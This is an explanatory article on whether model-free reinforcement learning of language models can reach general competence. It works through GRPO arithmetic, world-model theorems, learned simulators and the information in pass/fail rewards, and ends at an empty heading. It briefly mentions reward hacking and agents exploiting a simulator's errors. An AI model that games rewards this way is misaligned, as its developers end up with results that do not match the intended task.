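# Limits of model-free reinforcement learning: transfer from verifiable tasks, learning from language, and automated engineering

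## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. They increasingly apply it to tasks whose results another program can check, such as writing software and proving theorems, and the models have become very strong at these tasks. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026. In the same month, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews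 AI researchers on a podcast, remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve problems that difficult but still cannot do his video editor's job. Researchers disagree about why that gap exists and how long it will last.

The leading AI companies are betting that more training of the same kind will close the gap. Patel described the bet in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a company trains its models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied settings, it will "basically have built AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human competence). On this view, enough practice would produce general problem-solving habits, such as how to keep making progress for weeks on an open-ended job despite errors and ambiguity. Patel said those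 habits would have to enable a model that had practised only inside a data centre to give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race in Texas than Johnson could give himself, and to build SpaceX with 100 million dollars in 2002.

The companies already spend billions of dollars on such training. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026 (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The share was probably below a quarter six months earlier.

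### How developers make a present-day model

The first stage is pre-training. Developers collect a large body of text and other data and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network, whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model. It can continue a bug report with a plausible repair because it has processed many bug reports and repairs, but pre-training rewards only similarity to what people wrote, regardless of whether the repair works.

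According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, reinforcement learning at first mostly meant that people rewarded the answers they liked, which pushed the base model to express what it already knew in an agreeable way. Developers now rely increasingly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether the model succeeded.

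Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. An engineer puts its buggy source code into a container, a sealed set of files that software can copy and reset. The engineer adds a prompt with the bug report, a list of commands the model may issue, and tests that a correct repair must pass. The task, the tools (the commands) and the verifier (the tests) together form an environment.

The model then generates text that includes reasoning and commands, such as opening a file, searching for a function or running the program. Software executes each command and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. After perhaps fifty exchanges, it changes two lines in the date routine and stops. Everything from the prompt to that final state is one attempt (researchers also say rollout or episode). The tests then run, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

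A single attempt provides little information, so the training program runs many from the same starting point. In Patel's version of the example, a thousand copies of the model work at once, each in an identical container. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Those probabilities are its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do next. If, for simplicity, there are sixteen attempts, four might pass and twelve fail. In one common scheme, the program compares each reward with the group average, then shifts the weights so that the tokens of the four successful attempts become slightly more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the twelve failures slightly less. The policy gradient, a formula from the 1990s, sets the size and direction of the shift. An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the program applies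 the same result to all of them, including those spent on pointless file searches in an attempt that succeeded anyway. The model then starts the next task with the updated weights.

Training of this kind is model-free: it adjusts the policy directly from rewards, without teaching the network what a given command will do to the files. Model-based learning uses a model of how actions change the world, either to plan ahead or to generate practice data. A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict the effects of actions. Researchers disagree about whether language models acquire one anyway, as a by-product of predicting text.

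A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can still improve within a session by using what the session contains, which researchers call in-context learning, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. Continual learning is lasting improvement from use, and current products have little of it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Khurram Javed, a researcher who wants to build systems that never stop learning, named two exceptions, both from Cursor, which makes a code editor. One is its autocomplete model. As Javed understands it, Cursor gathers data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update for all of them, so no single user can teach the model something specific.

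### What counts as out-of-distribution

Much of the argument concerns tasks that are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training tasks. The term describes a relation. A tax return is out-of-distribution for a model whose only practice was on calendar bugs and perfectly ordinary for one that practised on ten thousand tax returns, so the term means something only when a speaker names the training tasks and the respect in which the new task differs. Starting from the calendar bug, the distance can grow in five steps:

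1. **New instances.** The model repairs a similar bug in a program that was not among its training tasks.
2. **Harder or longer instances.** Practice consisted of repairs that take an hour, and the new job is to rewrite the whole program over several weeks.
3. **New subjects.** The model answers questions in chemistry or contract law that have known answers. A program could check the result, but no such questions occurred in the reinforcement learning.
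4. **Tasks with no checkable answer.** The model judges whether the program's design is sound, or writes an essay that people will want to finish.
5. **Real work under changing conditions.** The model runs the company that sells the calendar. Customers and competitors react to what it does, results arrive after months or years, and nobody can restore the starting point and try again.

Transfer is the change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. The claim that reinforcement learning generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both kinds of task. Strong transfer from one programming task to another does not show whether training on code improves essay writing. Tasks may also differ in several ways at once. For a model trained on code, a long lawsuit is a new subject, lasts years, and involves opposing lawyers. Transfer can also be negative. Richard Sutton,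 one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that training a network on something new often damages what it had learned before.

Sutton also said in the same September 2025 interview that nobody knows exactly what a large language model has already learned, so a correct answer to a seemingly new problem is hard to interpret. For example, chemistry may be absent from a model's reinforcement learning but familiar from its pre-training. Because a high score from the finished model could come from either source, an experimenter has to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning to measure transfer from that stage.

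Forecasters have misjudged before how close success on a hard task is to general ability. In 2023 Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether a system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI, able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be another benchmark that AI would pass, like the ones before it. Patel conceded in July 2026, in *Grant Sanderson*, that Sanderson had been right, because AI had improved in a general way in the meantime but the gold medal marked no sudden change.

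### The sceptical argument

Several writers have argued against the companies' bet, though not all in the same way. Their combined argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Model-free reinforcement learning extracts little from each attempt.
2. It therefore needs tasks that a program can check and that developers can repeat, which means reset and try many times in parallel from the same starting point.
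3. Skill gained on such tasks carries over unreliably to tasks of other kinds.
4. Text, which might fill the gap through pre-training, is a lossy record of the world.

Hence the present recipe leaves large areas of competence out.

The first premise is about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that current models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. The figure is loose, but Patel expects even optimists to accept it. Sutton's account of learning suggests a reason. An agent that learns what its actions lead to can use everything it perceives, of which the reward is only a small part.

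The second premise, that a learner needs a great many attempts if it gains little from each, follows almost directly. Developers can copy a container a thousand times, but they cannot send a thousand copies of a model through the checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon will detect and block them. They cannot rerun an election or a court case at all.

The sceptics hold stronger and weaker versions of the third premise. Sutton makes the strongest claim, that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere." In his view, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds some solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works elsewhere. When networks do generalise well, he argues, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did. Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on environments, made a milder claim to Kantrowitz, that some generalisation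 demonstrably happens but there are "fundamental limitations". Patel called the matter an open empirical question, but took a hint from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that a model may degrade when it serves longer contexts than it trained on. Patel reasoned that if skill does not transfer from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to transfer from office exercises to founding a business, though he allowed that he might be reading too much into the remark.

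Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of the fourth premise. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If models learned much more from each attempt, they could learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and it would matter less that nobody can repeat the job a thousand times. If skill carried over reliably, practice on code would also prepare them for politics. If text recorded the world faithfully enough, pre-training would already have given models most of the competence they need, and reinforcement learning would only have to bring it out.

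### Two replies

Defenders of the bet can dispute the premises. In Patel's June summary of their view, training is a one-time cost that the companies spread over billions of sessions, so wasteful training hardly matters if the finished model learns fast within a session. People often need six months in a new job before they are useful on net, but a large enough context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) might hold six months of experience. Amodei disputes the premise about transfer. He argues, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, that plenty of generalisation is already visible, and that even without more of it, AI would come to do everything that people can verify.

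The other reply can grant the whole sceptical argument, because that argument is about the present recipe and recipes change. Its premises continue the numbering:

5. The missing pieces, such as algorithms that learn from fewer attempts, realistic simulators and lasting learning from use, are products of AI research and engineering.
6. The results of AI research and engineering are checkable.
7. AI systems become very good at checkable work, as they have in mathematics.

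Hence AI will supply the missing pieces, and the systems that result will have the general competence that today's lack.

To support the sixth premise, Patel cites held-out loss, a standard and easily computed measure of progress in pre-training. It is the prediction error on text that developers keep out of training. A better learning algorithm also helps far beyond the test that led to it. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, for translation, and it was later used to generate images. One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that defining the measure is the hard part. Somebody has to turn a vague aim into a number that a system cannot raise by reward hacking (earning reward without accomplishing the intended task), and Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI.

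### Who holds what

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human experts, was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics, which he takes as a preview of AI research, and not because he had decided that present models are general. On 24 November he still described them as worse than people at almost everything.

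Sutton objects to starting from human text and to freezing the weights at release, but not to reinforcement learning itself. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that a system that acts must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

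Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the second reply. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that there is too little evidence to be highly confident that better AI would speed up AI research through many rounds of improvement without more computing power or data. He puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert through such a process before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and expects limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI research runs without people.

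## Model-free training and world models

The sceptical argument begins with an objection to model-free reinforcement learning, but "model-free" can describe how a system learns, what the trained system contains, or how it chooses what to do. The way developers train language models today implies only that the models learn in a model-free way.

### Policies, values and transition models

Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the standard formalism. An agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows its policy. An action value gives the total it can expect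 if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy. A transition model is an estimate of $P$ that a system can use to compute where an action will probably lead without taking it.

A small maze shows how the estimate is useful. From the start, a left door leads to a western hall and a right door to an eastern hall, and each hall has a left and a right door, each leading to a room. Food worth 1 is in the room reached by going left twice. Two agents practise until both go there every time. The model-free agent stores a table of action values. The planner stores a map of the maze, which is its transition model, and records which room holds the food. The experimenter then moves the food to the room reached by going right twice, and carries each agent into the old room and the new one so that it observes the change.

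The planner corrects its note, checks the four routes on the map and goes right twice on its first try. The model-free agent has taken no action, so its table hasn't changed, and it goes left twice. If it moves each value halfway towards what it experiences, one fruitless trip lowers the value of "left in the western hall" from 1 to 0.5. The value of "left at the start" is still 1, because the agent updated it on the way in, before it found the room empty. After four trips the two values are about 0.06 and 0.31. The right door at the start still has the value 0, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action keeps going left. The model-free agent finds the food only when random exploration sends it right twice, and it then needs more trips to raise the value of the right door at the start.

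The planner's advantage lasts only as long as its map is correct. If the experimenter bricks up a door, the planner will walk into the wall. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, cover this failure and also describe Dyna, a compromise between planning and model-free learning. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its values, records what happened in its model, and then makes extra updates by replaying steps from the model. If it replays no steps, it is an ordinary model-free learner. Sutton is now a prominent critic of language models, but he doesn't object to model-free methods as such. In the preface, he and Barto explain that they chose the book's topics partly because of their long-standing interest in model-free methods that scale and need little computation.

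### The policy gradient and GRPO

Training a language model usually works on the policy directly. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\tau$ for a whole attempt. The probability of an attempt is a product of the model's choices and the world's responses, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(\tau) = \log P(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

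The training program has to compute how a small change in the weights would change the average reward $J$. The weights affect the middle sum only. They have no influence on how a computer responds to a given command, so the transition probabilities drop out of the derivative. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

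The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to shift the weights to make the chosen token more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and it sets the size and sign of the shift. The program needs a sample of the environment's response, but it never needs an estimate of $P$. Training is model-free in exactly the sense that the output of a command enters the formula only as context for the model's later tokens.

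Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used way to compute the advantage. It follows the scheme from the calendar example, which compares each reward with the group average, and adds one step: the program also divides by the group's standard deviation. If attempt $i$ earned the reward $r_i$, each of its tokens receives the advantage

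$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations sum to 1.5, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, because rarer successes are weighted more heavily. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

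A further device keeps the steps small. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes out the usual objective, in which each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 stops contributing to the update once a successful attempt has pushed it above 0.12, or a failed one has pushed it below 0.08. This matters only when the program makes several updates from the same batch of attempts.

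GRPO also does without a learned value function. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older method it derives from, trains a second network to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. According to the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, GRPO saves the memory that the second network would occupy but often draws far more samples per prompt, because it can judge an attempt only by comparing it with the others in the group. In *DeepSeekMath*, the group size was 64 and the training set held about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the set would take more than nine million attempts.

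### What "model-free" leaves open

Calling a language model "model-free" can mean that its training algorithm learned no transition model, that the trained agent contains none, or that the agent does not plan when it acts. The derivation above settles only the first claim.

Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained network, and the pre-training text includes many records of commands followed by their output. A base model that continues such a record with the right output is predicting what an action will do, at least in that setting. The model can also use such predictions to plan in text. In the calendar repair, it might write before editing that treating every fourth year as a leap year would break the test for 1900, and then choose a different edit. If attempts that contain such passages succeed more often, GRPO makes the passages more frequent, so a model-free algorithm can train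 an agent to plan.

These properties can also occur in other combinations. A chess program with hand-coded rules plans many moves ahead without learning a transition model. A coding agent that tries an edit, runs the tests and undoes the edit doesn't need to predict the result, because it observes the actual result in the container. A system may also have predictive knowledge that it never uses to compare plans.

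*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language agents as partial and scattered over prompts, weights, databases, tools and controlling code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. It also cites SimuRA, in which a language model simulates the outcome of each candidate action before the agent chooses one. Engineers can therefore add planning when an agent acts without changing how the language model was trained. LeCun's requirement that a system predict the consequences of its own actions concerns what the agent contains and how it chooses, so a description of a training algorithm such as GRPO cannot show whether a language model meets it.

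Part of the trouble is that the term "world model" is used broadly. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of dynamics, and one can regard even a bare policy as containing a model implicitly. By that usage any agent has a world model, so the claim that an agent has one is useful only if there is a criterion the agent could fail.

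### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model as any estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a bounded error. They prove that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have such an estimate encoded in its policy, however the agent was built or trained. The conference version is Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025).

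The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, is given a goal, and always takes the same action for the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the workshop, then in the next step switch on the lathe", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate.

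An outsider can recover a transition probability by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot can push a jammed door that opens on 30% of pushes, a figure the outsider does not know. The outsider gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways: step left first and then have the door open at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or step right first and then have it open more than $r$ times in ten pushes. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier option, and its first step reveals the choice.

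The outsider repeats this for $r = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. The chance of at most two openings in ten is 38%, so at $r = 2$ a competent robot steps right. The chance of at most three is 65%, so at $r = 3$ it steps left. The switch falls at the median number of openings, and the outsider concludes that the door opens on about three pushes in ten. Longer goals narrow the estimate. An imperfect agent blurs it: with $\delta = 0.4$, a robot could also step left at $r = 2$ without violating the assumption, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. The same procedure works for every state, action and outcome, and together the answers make up the whole transition function. For each one the error satisfies

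$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ the estimate.

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can make up for unreliability. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but on goals of depth 1,001, the bound is still about 0.06. For a transition with probability 0.001, however, the bound at depth 101 and $\delta = 0.1$ is nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may be ignorant of events that almost never happen.

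The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. An agent that only has to reach a state in the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The robot will push the door if pushing opens it on 30% of tries and kicking on 20%, and it will also push if the figures are 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even the policy of a perfect agent of this kind places no useful limit on any transition probability.

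This exception is relevant to language models because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the training literature often treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. There is then no next state to predict. This description fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but an agent that searches, edits and tests for hours faces a task with many dependent steps, so the theorem applies to it to some extent.

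Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour, which let the agents handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the assumption of competence, but the method still worked because average performance was good. The environment was very small, so the experiment does not show that the method would work on anything like a language model.

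### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their proof shows that a general agent must contain a world model, but it does not rule out producing such an agent by model-free training. If GRPO on millions of tasks produced an agent with the required competence, the theorem implies that the agent would have learned a world model during training. Defenders of the companies' bet can welcome that result. Sceptics can point out that the proof assumes broad competence, and whether present training achieves it is what the two sides dispute. The theorem also supports the sceptics in another way, because it implies that if the dynamics of some domain are too hard to learn, no agent of any design can be reliably good at long tasks there.

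The word "contain" also overstates the result, which is that an outsider could calculate the transition probabilities from enough of the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. An outsider could do the same with an enormous lookup table from goals to actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about a companion theorem from 2024, on agents that adapt to changed environments, which leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the outsider's method depends on giving the agent a series of known goals. It studies agents that are not told their goal and must work out their situation from their own history, which requires them to hold the knowledge in memory.

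Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) holds that under partial observation, good performance does not by itself reveal the transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. The two results are compatible because Cifuentes states goals in terms of the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes concedes that the result fails for goals stated in terms of what the agent observes, since if every state looks the same, a perfect agent need not know how the states are connected. Observable goals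 are more realistic, and for those Nayebi proved a weaker but still substantial result, that the agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for clearly different predictions.

Cifuentes's proof also shows that, because the test goals have no deadline, an agent can fulfil its part by moving at random until it happens to return to the door. The agent needs intelligence only for its first choice, which is between two probabilities. Cifuentes remarks that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

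Requiring competence on every goal is another weakness, since real agents do well on some tasks and fail outright on others. Nayebi instead used average performance over the test goals, but this leaves an error that longer goals cannot remove. With an average shortfall of 5%, the error bound never drops below 5 percentage points. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that uniform competence is impossible for a large class of agents. An imperfect agent that looks only at the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The guarantee of an arbitrarily accurate model at sufficient depth therefore does not apply to such agents.

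Lu and colleagues offer a guarantee for single transitions instead of the whole world. If an agent does well on the goals that test a particular step, its policy reveals the probability of that step, with an error of order $1/n$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. Their procedure checks the agent against the true probability, so an evaluator can use it only where that probability is already known. Still, a guarantee for single transitions fits practice better because success in web tasks, as they observe, often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting the checkout form, and an agent can model such steps correctly while its model of everything else is wrong.

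Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated exactly how much the best policy for one reward reveals about an environment. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and then learns this policy, gains $n \log_2 m$ bits of information, because each of the $m^n$ possible policies is best in an equal share of all possible environments. In an environment the size of Richens and colleagues' experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description takes 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore master one goal while knowing very little about its environment. Mastering a wider range of goals requires it to know more, so the variety of the training tasks may matter more than their number.

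### Training inside a learned simulation

Explicitly model-based training builds a transition model directly instead of relying on one to form. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents a recent example, Dreamer 4, which learns control tasks from video. One network compresses the video frames into a compact code. A second network, a transformer, receives these codes interleaved with the recorded actions and learns to predict the next code. Once both networks have trained on recorded video and actions, the developers extend the second so that it also outputs actions for a given task and predicts rewards. In the last phase, the agent practises inside its own predictions. It chooses an action, the network predicts the result, and the agent chooses its next action in response. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the actions that led to predicted reward.

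This changes the second premise of the sceptical argument, which holds that developers need tasks they can reset and repeat. A learned simulation can start from the same moment a thousand times even if the world it imitates cannot be reset. The policy updates may still be model-free, as in GRPO, with imagined attempts in place of real ones. The agent also need not plan when it acts, since training may have produced a policy that responds directly. Dreamer 4 therefore need not deliberate even though it learns from a transition model, while a reasoning language model may deliberate at length after training without one.

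The agent may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. Small errors also accumulate. If each predicted step were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a sequence of 100 steps would be right throughout only 37% of the time. Dreamer 4 trains its predicting network with an objective that counters this drift and also lets the network generate each step with little computation, which matters when the agent must practise for very many steps.

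Language models can also serve as simulators, but on present evidence they are rather poor ones unless something restricts them. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm move coloured blocks close together, using a search in which a language model predicted the result of each move. When the search considered every possible move, it found no rewarding state within its budget of four simulations, and the robot did not finish three blocks within ten steps. In the other version, the language model first listed the feasible moves, such as lifting a block with nothing on top of it, and predicted the results of only those. The search then succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With a perfect list of feasible moves, the robot finished in two steps.

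With five blocks, the restricted search roughly doubled the robot's reward, from 0.79 to 1.56. With seven, it turned an average loss of 0.84 into a gain of 0.21, though results varied widely across the four runs. The experiment is small, and Khetarpal and colleagues wrote the feasibility rules into the prompt by hand. The results suggest that a language model's predictions are useful in some places but harmful if a planner trusts them everywhere, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' patchwork.

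A learned simulation also needs training data. Dreamer 4 started with recordings that pair video with the actions that produced it, and developers can collect such pairs in bulk for a computer game or a command line. Nobody has a comparable record of Senate campaigns, because each one happens once and most of what influenced voters was never recorded. A simulator of the 1948 Texas race would have to rely largely on what people wrote about it.

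## How much is learned from each attempt

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that model-free reinforcement learning extracts too little from each attempt to learn enough from one real campaign. A learner that could do so would not need a simulator of the 1948 race. Part of the premise follows from simple arithmetic.

### The ceiling on a pass/fail reward

A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure carries $-\log_2(1-p)$, so a surprising result carries more than an expected one. The average is

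$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and no algorithm can get more than this, on average, from the reward alone. At $p = 0.5$ it is 1 bit, the maximum. At $p = 0.001$ a pass would carry about 10 bits, but it happens once in a thousand attempts, and each failure carries only 0.0014 bits because failure was nearly certain anyway. The average is about 0.011 bits.

The model usually learns nothing from such a task under GRPO, because a group with no passes produces no update. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one pass with probability $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%, so the program runs about a thousand attempts for each group that changes the model. A task the model passes 99.9% of the time is just as uninformative. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they dropped groups with identical rewards.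 Permanently removing problems the model solved at least 90% of the time also helped.

### Next-token prediction by comparison

In pre-training, a model is given the right answer at every token. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated how much more information this provides than reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes roughly 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the information it gains at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord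 guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

The gap in information between a pass/fail mark and the correct answer grows with the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, the mark gives as much information as the answer, because a wrong mark shows that the other answer is right. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the correct answer gives 10 bits, while a mark on a single guess gives about 0.011 bits on average. Programs and proofs have far more than 1,024 possible versions.

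John Schulman and colleagues tested a consequence of this reasoning in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025. If training delivers few bits, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. In some runs they froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on. The smallest add-on, with 3 million weights, reached the same accuracy as training all eight billion. In supervised training, where the model learns from worked answers token by token, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. The results fit the estimate but do not prove it, since a small add-on would also be enough if the base model needed only a slight adjustment to use skills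 it already had.

By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts, less than a megabyte. That was enough to turn a base model into a strong reasoner, which suggests that bits are a poor measure of useful learning. A model gains nothing of value by memorising the 33 or so bits in a ten-digit telephone number on a web page, whereas the one bit recording whether a repair passed its tests concerns exactly what the developer wants. Ord concedes this, and adds that his figures are upper limits on what is actually learned.

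Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning works despite learning little from each attempt. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten updates, which pre-training practically never does. It also beats repeated supervised training on the model's own successful attempts, even though that training provides a signal at every token. Millidge thinks most of that signal concerns incidental wording and drowns out the part relevant to success. He calls the account speculative and gives no measurements. The comparison is also confounded, because supervised training on successes ignores the failures, which the policy gradient uses.

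### Credit assignment

Even an informative one-bit reward doesn't identify which of the model's choices led to it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and GRPO avoids the problem by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage.

In the calendar example, four of sixteen attempts passed, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose eight of the sixteen included a file search that had no effect on the result. If two of those eight passed, their advantages cancel, because 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58. But chance produces that split only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, the update makes the useless search more or less likely. These errors average out over many groups, which is one reason training needs so many groups.

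A longer attempt contains more incidental choices, and each adds random variation to the update. If only one decision affects the result, the variance of this noise grows in proportion to the attempt's length, and the program needs proportionally more attempts for an equally reliable update. Longer tasks are also passed less often. If every step goes right 99% of the time and the agent can't repair mistakes, it completes a 50-step task 61% of the time but a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time. At that lower rate, about one in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain a pass. Real agents do repair mistakes, so their pass rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

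Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in an October 2025 interview with Patel that this kind of training rewards every mistake in an attempt that happens to succeed. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's remark that training models on month-long projects would be slow because they would learn only one bit of information a month.

### What a transition model would save

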